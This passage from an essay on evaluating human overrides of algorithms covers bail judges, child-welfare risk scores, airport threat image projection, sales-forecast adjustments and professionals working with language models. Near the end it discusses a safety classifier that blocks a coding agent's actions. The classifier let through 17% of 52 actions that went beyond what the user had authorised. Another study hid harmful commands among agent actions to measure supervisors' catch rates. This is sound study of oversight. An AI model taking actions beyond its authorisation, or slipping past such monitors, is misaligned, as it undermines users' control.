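Suppose following the score in every case would raise the share of defendants given cash bail by 20 percentage points. A judge who always sees the score follows it in 70% of disagreements, but a judge in the trial, who sees it in half the cases, never gets used to it and follows it in only 50%. Full adoption would raise the use of cash bail by 0.70 × 20 = 14 points, while the estimate from the trial would be 0.50 × 20 = 10 points.

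A trial can also overstate the effect. A judge with time to respond to only a few high-risk warnings might take each one seriously in a trial that shows half of them, but not when all of them are shown. A judge who sees more of the score's mistakes may also trust it less and so follow it less.

The original team had tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu object that this test only reshuffled the order of the cases. The judge saw the score half the time in any order, so the test couldn't detect an effect of how often the judge saw it. In their simulations on the trial's data, changing how often judges saw the score altered its estimated effect on decisions about non-white women by up to a factor of ten, with little change for white men. But the simulations assume that judges respond as the theory describes, and Raji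 and Liu leave testing that assumption to future work.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose measuring such changes directly. Imagine four groups of doctors who all make a diagnosis in the same week:

| Doctors' experience with the AI | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- |
| Have never used it | 80% |
| Use it this week for the first time | 86% |
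| Have used it for months and still have it | 83% |
| Used it for months and lost it this week | 77% |

The immediate effect is 86 − 80 = 6 points. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the AI, is 83 − 86 = −3 points. Adding the two gives the global effect of 3 points, which is what a hospital would gain from lasting adoption. The skilling effect is 77 − 80 = −3 points, meaning that months of assistance have made the doctors worse at working without it.

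If a tool does harm at first and helps later, doctors should practise with it before using it to treat patients. If its benefit fades, doctors may have started accepting everything it recommends or ignoring all of it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

A trial that randomises each case separately mixes the four groups, because every doctor has some experience with the AI, even when its advice is hidden. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether or not it is right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that shows the AI's advice in half the cases will understate the gain in accuracy from full adoption by 6 percentage points. If people instead lose patience with the AI's mistakes, the trial will overstate the gain.

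Their alternative randomly assigns people to always have the AI, never have it, gain it at staggered dates or lose it at staggered dates. This "stepped double wedge" design can estimate all four effects without bias, but it needs many people. In one simulation with the 20-point change above, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when there were about 175 or more decision-makers. When the change was 5 points, it needed nearly 3,700. A court with one judge can't use it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the problem in any way.

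### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Sometimes nobody has run a randomized trial, but an office has assigned its cases almost at random. For example, many courts assign defendants to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 commit a new crime, and the lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 do. As with Dane County, we can subtract one set of results from the other. The lenient judge releases 90 more people who offend (90 more false negatives) and 210 more who do not (210 fewer false positives). If the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge does, these figures describe the 300 defendants whom only the lenient judge would release, 30% of whom offend.

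A researcher can then ask whether a risk score would have chosen better among those 300. Angelova and colleagues use such differences between judges to study overrides in a mid-Atlantic city. But a researcher can't tell from the data how the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released.

Comparing judges this way is valid only if the assignment of cases is as good as random. If the court sends violent cases to its most experienced judge, differences between defendants will look like differences between judges. The judges must also affect outcomes only through the decision under study. If a lenient judge also orders more drug treatment, fewer defendants might reoffend because of the treatment rather than the leniency.

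An insurance office that assigns AI drafts to reviewers in rotation could use this design with little extra work. The final letters from a reviewer who changes almost nothing approximate what the AI would produce alone, and the office can compare them with letters from colleagues who intervene more.

### Planting known errors

None of these designs works well when real errors are extremely rare. Airport screeners may never see a bomb, so counting the bombs they find doesn't measure how well they search. Airports deal with this by planting known errors, also called seeded errors.

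In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag while a screener inspects passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. If not, staff search the bag. The system records every inserted threat as a hit or a miss, which gives a catch rate based on a known number of threats.

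In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1,199,838 planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores for detecting these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

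But the scores overstated how well the screeners detected threats. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the planted images, some of which look artificial. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who scores 90% on planted threats will detect 90% of real ones. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners or tracking their performance over time.

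Even a comparison needs many planted errors. Statistical reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were needed to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 159 images per screener.

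By the last half-year, a screener had to see 324 images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. Average scores had risen, which left little room to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

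Planting errors also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so frequent planted threats keep screeners alert, and the measured catch rate doesn't apply to a checkpoint without planted threats. A screener used to artificial threats may also wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted image.

The airport data also lacked a false alarm rate, so a screener who flagged every bag would have scored 100%. The system counted rejected bags, but many of those contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. Showing screeners complete, prepared images of harmless bags alongside dangerous ones would solve this.

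An office can plant errors to help estimate how many real ones got through. Suppose the insurance office plants 50 wrong letters and the reviewer corrects 30 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also corrected 36 real errors, there were probably about 36 ÷ 0.60 = 60 real errors, so about 24 remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they were easier, the reviewer might correct 40 of the 50, and the office would estimate 36 ÷ 0.80 = 45 real errors and believe that only 9 remained.

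Researchers have used the same technique on people who supervise coding agents, by hiding harmful commands among the actions awaiting approval. This again measures only a catch rate, so the harm from real mistakes has to be estimated from other data.

### Asking experts afterwards

The cheapest design is to have experts review past cases and judge whether each intervention was right. This works best when the case file contains the answer, as when a decision depends on the wording of an insurance policy. To estimate the catch rate, the experts also need to review a random sample of the cases that nobody changed.

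Expert review is weak evidence in bail cases. An expert can judge whether the decision was reasonable given the file, but can't know any better than the judge what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The expert may also know less than the judge, who saw the defendant in person, so an override that looks baseless from the file might have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

Knowing the outcome can sway the experts, so they should judge without seeing it, as in the coding-agent study described earlier. The insurance office can also hide which version came from the AI and which from the reviewer, so that distrust of either one doesn't lower the experts' ratings.

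Agreement between experts is reassuring but doesn't prove they are right. Two specialists with the same training may miss the same things, and a study that treats their opinion as the correct answer will mark people wrong for noticing what the specialists missed.

### Why experience may never settle it

Most supervisors have no study to rely on, so they watch the machine for a few months and form an opinion. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that this approach can fail even if the supervisor watches forever.

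In their model, a supervisor faces a long series of similar decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy. For each patient, the supervisor has their own judgment and the machine's recommendation. They don't know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, so they start with a belief about it and update that belief whenever they see whether the machine was right. But they see this only if they act, because only a biopsy reveals whether the patient had the disease.

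Suppose a doctor is right about 85% of patients, whether ill or healthy. The machine is right about either 90% or 80% of them, and the doctor doesn't know which. One patient in ten is ill, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the chance of illness is at least 10%.

Suppose the machine is the better kind and the doctor has begun to follow it. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Each ill patient it flags multiplies the odds that it is the better kind by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, while each false alarm multiplies them by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. With equal numbers of both, the doctor soon loses faith in the machine, even though it is the better kind. The doctor has overlooked the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, compared with only 720 that the worse machine would have cleared.

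The doctor then goes back to their own judgment and orders biopsies for the patients they suspect are ill. The machine's recommendation no longer affects who gets a biopsy, so the evidence is fair. The machine is right about nine in ten of these patients, and nine right answers with one wrong one raise the odds by about 44%. The doctor regains trust in the machine and starts following it again, and false alarms then reduce that trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the machine is better and the disease is rare enough.

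When the disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake. Suppose 70% of patients are ill, the machine is now the worse kind, and the treatment is a risky operation that the doctor performs only if illness is at least 70% likely. Among 1,000 patients, the machine correctly flags 560 who are ill and wrongly flags 60 who are healthy. A doctor who follows it sees about nine successes for every failure and grows more confident in it. The doctor never operates on the 140 ill patients it missed, and so doesn't find out that they were ill. The doctor might still discover the truth, but might also settle permanently on the wrong belief.

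A supervisor who regularly overrides a good machine may therefore have no prejudice against it. The setting itself can prevent people from learning, according to ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work. Prejudice makes the problem worse. In one version of the model, a supervisor who gives enough extra weight to the machine's errors permanently concludes that a better machine is worse.

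The model is theoretical and uses no data from real supervisors. De Véricourt and Gurkan assume that supervisors ignore every case they can't verify, and show that the problem disappears if supervisors either see the outcome of every case or draw the right inference from the unverified ones. That inference is hard for a busy doctor to make, but a clinic could approximate seeing every outcome by following up a random sample of all its patients, including those whom neither the doctor nor the machine flagged, and judging the machine on that sample alone.

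## Do human overrides improve decisions in practice?

In a large study of bail decisions, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm whose advice they could override. Studies of child protection are more favourable to human judgment. In a trial with office professionals, people improved on the work of weak AI models but did worse than strong models working alone.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

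The bail study, by Angelova and colleagues, covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case the judge received a report with the defendant's record, separate risk scores for missing a court date and for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Altogether they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

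Some overrides reflect a different policy rather than a different prediction. A judge who thinks the court jails too many people will release more defendants than the algorithm recommends. More defendants will then miss court or commit crimes, even if the judge ranks them by risk exactly as the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

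Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them (17%) later miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 112 of those (14%) would have missed a court date or been arrested again, the judge's misconduct rate is 3 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, because the judge released a riskier group. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would show no gap.

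Selective labels make the 112 hard to measure, so Angelova and colleagues estimate it from differences between judges, whom the court assigns to cases almost at random. They take all defendants up to a given risk score and plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. Then they extend the trend line to a release rate of 100%, where every outcome would be observed. The line at that point gives the misconduct rate for the whole group, which is 14.7% when the group includes all defendants. Repeating this at many score cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

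In the 2023 working paper, misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. They estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

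Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, which means they tended to jail defendants who were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, although sampling error makes that number very rough. Releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate among released defendants, but the number who committed misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 defendants.

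The 90% figure is robust. In one check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This result depends on the near-random assignment, without which the same records would be consistent with any share from 0% to 98%. The comparison with random release is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% of judges to nearly all of them.

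After weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, Angelova and colleagues still found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. One who worried mainly about violent crime could look careless on the overall misconduct rate for releasing people who then missed court dates. Concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the result either, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps between their release rates for white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

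The setting may have put the judges at a disadvantage. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. Judges elsewhere may do better, as the judge in Dane County seems to have.

### What the better judges do differently

To see what sets good overrides apart, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups: those at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the algorithm, and all the others. Misconduct rates averaged 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's in the weaker group and 1.5 points below in the better group. The better group is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, since it would include a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse.

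The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so their override rates could not be used to tell them apart. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not distinguish the groups either. The only trait that did was a career in law enforcement. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with 62 judges and several traits tested, this difference could be due to chance.

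Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied hiring at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation. Angelova and colleagues note that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. This suggests that many of those managers overestimated how well they could judge applicants, but it doesn't show that any particular override was wrong.

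The better bail judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate. In reality, the better judges did better than the model of their decisions and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the other factors they considered helped the first group and hurt the second.

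Some of this information was in the written report. The weaker judges put more weight on a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predict misconduct poorly. They put less weight on warnings from the court's pretrial staff, such as a warning that the defendant posed a threat to a victim, even though these warnings do predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also set cash bail more often, by about 10 percentage points among defendants with the same risk score. The better judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision prevented misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from those measures rather than from better choices about whom to release.

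The two groups of judges reacted differently to hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually granted the release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Among all judges, the extra detentions were mostly of defendants whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

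Angelova and colleagues also surveyed 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting cash bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. This fits the court records, but the sample is small and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

Judges may also override for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice is blamed less if things go wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that elections have a similar influence. Judges facing re-election became much more likely to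 follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so overrides can become much rarer without decisions getting any better.

### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

A computer fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how professionals respond to wrong advice in real cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records on the family. When the model predicts a very high risk that the child will be placed in foster care, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

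The county later discovered that the software had been reading some of the values in these records as zero. Most scores were still right or close, but some were far too low or too high.

The workers did not rely only on the faulty scores. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and to around 30% of the rest. These choices look good in hindsight, because among the cases they investigated in this range, the county later provided services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and in only 15% of the others.

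Scores that were too high caused more problems. When the system showed that workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation, they investigated 66% of the time. When it showed this by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the time. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but workers only partly corrected these errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call, could look up the correct records that the model had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. People who had always worked with a score might not catch the same errors, and the study can't show whether they would.

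The study's main weakness is that the fault didn't affect families at random. Reading a value as zero could change a family's score only if the true value wasn't zero, so the families with wrong scores were more likely to have something on record. Workers might have treated these families differently whatever score they saw.

In a 2022 follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing 23,626 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, adjusting for the correct score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Calls whose displayed score was too low had about 70% higher odds of an investigation than correctly scored calls. A low score is unlikely to make workers more willing to investigate, so these families probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed. Calls whose score was too high had about 19% higher odds, which suggests that inflated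 scores sometimes swayed workers.

The follow-up also found that introducing the tool did not change existing disparities by race and poverty in who was investigated, but that the workers' decisions produced much smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar score in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

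Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into one index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff). They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them.

The teams chose different children to investigate when they had the score, but they did not simply follow it. They investigated about as many families as before, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the teams had no score. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer of the worrying hospital visits later, although this difference was only marginally significant.

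Grimon and Mills think the score helped even teams that didn't follow it by saving them some of the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. The score summarised that history but did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Teams with the score mentioned siblings and custody more often in their notes, and more often compared the present with the past.

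The teams also had to decide whether another visit would help, while a high score means only that a child is at risk. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. A team that decides against visiting one of them may be right even if the score is accurate and the child later comes to harm. Anyone who judged that decision only by the child's later injuries would wrongly count it as a harmful override.

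The trial did not test the algorithm alone, because the law did not allow an experiment without human decisions. Grimon and Mills instead used the trial's data to estimate how the algorithm would have done. They conclude that the teams with scores probably did better than the algorithm would have, both at protecting children and at treating groups fairly. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself. The same workers handled families with and without scores, and people who always had the score might use it differently, an objection Raji and Liu also raised about the Dane County trial.

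*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said the algorithm relied too much on the past. That is a fair criticism of a model built on old records, but caseworkers could easily give the same reason for any override, so it doesn't show which overrides were right.

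### Professionals working with stronger models

Bail and child-protection scores are simple tools that leave out much of the case. Large language models can do whole pieces of professional work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested what people add to these models. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks such as revising a report or analysing an experiment, and randomly assigned each of them one of 13 models or no AI. Experienced professionals then graded the work out of 7. Merali also had the models do some of the same tasks alone.

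The comparison covers tasks that involved analysis and writing but no outside tools. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with any of the models averaged 4.34. But it made no detectable difference to the grade which model they had:

| | AI alone | Person with AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models | about 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | +0.6 to +1.0 |
| Strongest models | about 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 | −0.7 to −1.7 |

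People improved the weaker models' work, but people working with the strongest models did worse than those models did alone. The models date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds for today's stronger models, human involvement would lower performance by more.

Merali offers two explanations. People may be able to improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and make anything much better worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Or they may stop once the work seems good enough. The second explanation doesn't fit well with how participants were paid. They earned $15 for a task and another $15 if it got a grade of 5 or more, and the average grade was 4.3, so many of them missed the bonus. With the best models, many could probably have earned it by submitting the AI's answer unchanged, but perhaps they couldn't tell how good it was.

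However, participants worked with a chatbot from the start instead of getting the AI's finished answer to approve or change, so this trial did not test reviewing. Some of them may have spoiled a good draft, while others may never have got one because they asked for help with only part of the task. An office would need to know which was happening, since better instructions to the AI would fix the second problem but not the first. The 500 participants were also spread over 13 models and a control group, which left only a few dozen per model on average.

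Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, so an employer could gain from a better model even if the grades stayed the same.

### What earlier experiments found

Merali's result matches a pattern in older experiments. In 2021, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that measured the accuracy of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help were the most accurate in only 16 of them.

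In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Combining the two tended to improve the result where people were better than the AI, and to make it worse where the AI was better.

They also found losses in tasks that involved making decisions and more promising results in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The more promising results may not last, because the experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, when few models could write better than a professional. Merali's participants were also mostly creating things, and there were losses when they worked with the strongest models.

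These averages come largely from experiments in which people had no more information than the AI. Grimon and Mills argue that the social workers in their study did well because, as part of their job, they knew what the caller had said and which records the score used.

### What makes an override likely to help

An insurance reviewer who has spoken to the customer can correct a letter that the AI wrote without knowing about the call. A reviewer who has only the same file as the AI has to interpret it better than the AI did, which becomes harder with each new model. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

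The extra information people have can also concern what the organisation wants. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by van Donselaar and colleagues on shop managers who changed a computer's stock orders, taking account of the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the software left out. If overrides keep succeeding because people use the same missing information, the organisation can add it to the system. Angelova and colleagues recommend doing this with the factors that the better judges used.

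People who have useful information still need to learn which parts of it matter. The bail judges had plenty of practice, but their performance was fairly stable. A judge whose released defendants had a misconduct rate 1 percentage point further above the algorithm's in the first half of the judge's cases had, on average, a rate 0.69 points further above it in the second half. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about the released defendants who committed misconduct, but they did not test this. Such feedback would also leave out everyone the judge had jailed, so a judge who jailed too many harmless people could keep making that mistake for years, like the doctors in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model.

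Because judges differ, giving the best ones more freedom and restricting the others might improve decisions, but the best ones are hard to identify. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues consider most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rank judges reliably. A court that restricted the judges with the worst records would also restrict some who had merely been unlucky.

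## How does a poor baseline mislead?

Intervention yield depends on the machine as well as the person. If a court replaced its risk score with a much worse one, more of its judges' overrides would be right, even though the judges had not improved.

The insurance reviewer fixed 60% of the wrong letters, tried and failed to fix another 7%, and changed about 4% of the right ones. Suppose the reviewer keeps these rates but works with an AI that gets 400 letters in 1,000 wrong instead of 60.

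| | AI with 60 errors | AI with 400 errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections | 36 | 240 |
| Failed corrections | 4 | 27 |
| Harmful overrides | 16 | 10 |
| Neutral changes | 24 | 15 |
| All changes | 80 | 292 |
| Intervention yield | 45% | 82% |
| Right letters before review | 940 | 600 |
| Right letters after review | 960 | 830 |

The yield has almost doubled and the reviewer is no better. (A real reviewer would probably become more suspicious of such a bad AI, which would change the numbers again.)

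The reviewer does prevent far more errors than before, but something cheaper might have prevented them too. Suppose 200 of the 240 corrections fixed a wrong date or policy number, which a simple program could have looked up. Only the other 40 then needed the reviewer. Compared with the AI alone, review adds 230 right letters, worth $46,000 if a wrong letter costs $200. Compared with the AI plus the program, which would get 800 letters right, it adds only 30, worth $6,000. Reading the letters costs $5,000, so the net value of review falls from $41,000 to $1,000.

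*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) makes a similar distinction, based on research on sales forecasts. People can improve a computer's forecast when the forecast is poor or when they have important information that the software lacks. The first advantage disappears once somebody fixes the software.

### Forecast value added

In sales forecasting, software predicts how many units of each product will sell, and planners then adjust some of the predictions. Companies have a routine way to measure each step's contribution, called forecast value added, which is the change in accuracy that the step brings about (Gilliland, 2013, *FVA*).

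The calculation compares three forecasts with actual sales. The naive forecast assumes that next week's sales will equal last week's. The statistical forecast comes from the software, and the final forecast includes the planners' adjustments. In Gilliland's example, the average errors are:

| Forecast | Average error | Gain over naive | Gain over statistical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 50% | | |
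| Statistical | 40% | 10 points | |
| Final | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

The software gained 10 points over the naive forecast, and the planners then lost 2 of them. A manager who compared the final forecast only with the naive one would see an 8-point gain and might credit the planners for it.

The naive forecast is still useful because it shows whether the software forecasts well. At the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, the software beat the naive forecast by 5 points on average, and the planners' adjustments then lost 2 points. For many products, though, the software did considerably worse than the naive forecast. A planner could look skilled on those products just by undoing the software's mistakes.

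The naive forecast can be too easy to beat. If a shop sells 1,000 units in the last week of December and 100 in the first week of January, the naive forecast drops from 1,000 to 100 in a week. Gilliland suggests that companies whose forecasting process adds no value use something steadier, such as a moving average, if it performs better than the existing process. A moving average would often also be harder for planners to beat.

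Companies can also weaken the statistical forecast unintentionally. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that some forecasters sometimes fitted their software to only the last six months of sales. If those months don't include a December, the software can't predict the Christmas rush. A planner who adds the rush by hand then gets credit for knowledge that a few more years of data would have supplied.

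The best available alternative has also changed. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on a large language model that revises the statistical forecast and must support its revisions with evidence. A company that could use such an agent should compare its planners with the agent too.

### Which adjustments help

Fildes and Goodwin studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their statistical forecasts, and a food manufacturer adjusted 91%. At the three non-retail companies, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

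Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large adjustment takes some courage, so planners make one only when they have good information. Planners seemed to make many of the small ones to show that they were still doing their job.

Downward adjustments also helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments at the three companies went in the wrong direction, as when the software predicts 600 sales, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame these mistakes on optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. If the companies had banned upward adjustments, the downward ones alone would have reduced the average error by over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend a ban, since planners sometimes know about a promotion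 that the software doesn't account for.

Upward adjustments by the retailer's planners raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But many of the planners were estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out of stock, rather than predicting the most likely sales. If the software predicted 500 sales, a planner entered 550 to be safe and the shop sold 500, the planner's figure would count as an error even though the shop had the stock it wanted. The accuracy scores therefore didn't measure how well the planners set stock levels. Calling these figures forecasts was still a problem, because other managers could easily misread them.

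*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments to software forecasts typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. A procedure that removed bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them, so a company may be able to keep its planners' adjustments and correct their usual mistakes.

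Asking for fewer adjustments may also help. According to Gilliland, the mattress company Tempur-Pedic stopped making its salespeople adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", which reduced frivolous changes.

### Careless and careful reviewers

When a company wants to replace a human check with an automatic one, the human becomes the baseline. Suppose the insurance office tests a program that finds 30 of the 60 wrong letters. A reviewer at the end of a long shift might find 12, and a rested one 36. If the test compares the program with the tired reviewer, the seller could truthfully claim that it finds two and a half times as many errors as a human. The office could still end up with a worse check than it had if its reviewers are usually rested.

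Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares auto mode with two baselines. In auto mode, a classifier sorts a programming agent's actions into safe and dangerous and blocks the dangerous ones, so that the user needn't approve each action. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it let 17% through. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approvals, but arguably worse for people who check every action carefully. Users accept 93% of approval requests, but that figure alone doesn't show how many users check carefully.

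The office should measure its reviewers during an ordinary week, since those are the people the program would replace. It should also measure how well they do when rested. If shorter shifts would let most reviewers catch 36 errors at a reasonable cost, the program has to catch more than 36.

### When the reviewer helps to set the right answer

Treating the final letter as the right answer is the easiest way to decide which letters were wrong, but it means judging reviewers against their own decisions. All 80 changes then count as corrections and the 20 missed errors count as right letters, so the reviewer's yield and catch rate are both 100%. The AI's accuracy appears to be 92%, the share of letters the reviewer left unchanged, when it was actually 94%. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, because the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it.

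A milder version of this problem, which is easier to overlook, affects Anthropic's sample of 52 dangerous actions. Anthropic drew the sample from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This is a reasonable way to find real examples, but it leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed afterwards.

Suppose there were 100 dangerous actions. Employees refused 40, someone flagged 12 others later, and nobody noticed the remaining 48. Measured on the 52 known cases, the employees would have a catch rate of 77% (40/52), but their true rate was 40%. The classifier's score could be too high if it missed the same subtle cases that the employees missed, or too low if it caught many of them, because those catches wouldn't be counted.

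Even sales figures partly depend on the planner. If 700 customers want a product but a planner lowers the forecast from 700 to 500 and the shop stocks only 500, it sells 500 and the lowered forecast looks perfect. This could make downward adjustments look better than they are wherever companies record sales instead of demand. It may explain some of their advantage over upward adjustments, although optimism is also a plausible reason the upward ones do badly.

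The insurance office can avoid most of this with the blind expert review described earlier, as long as the experts also judge letters that the reviewer did not change.

### When the work changes

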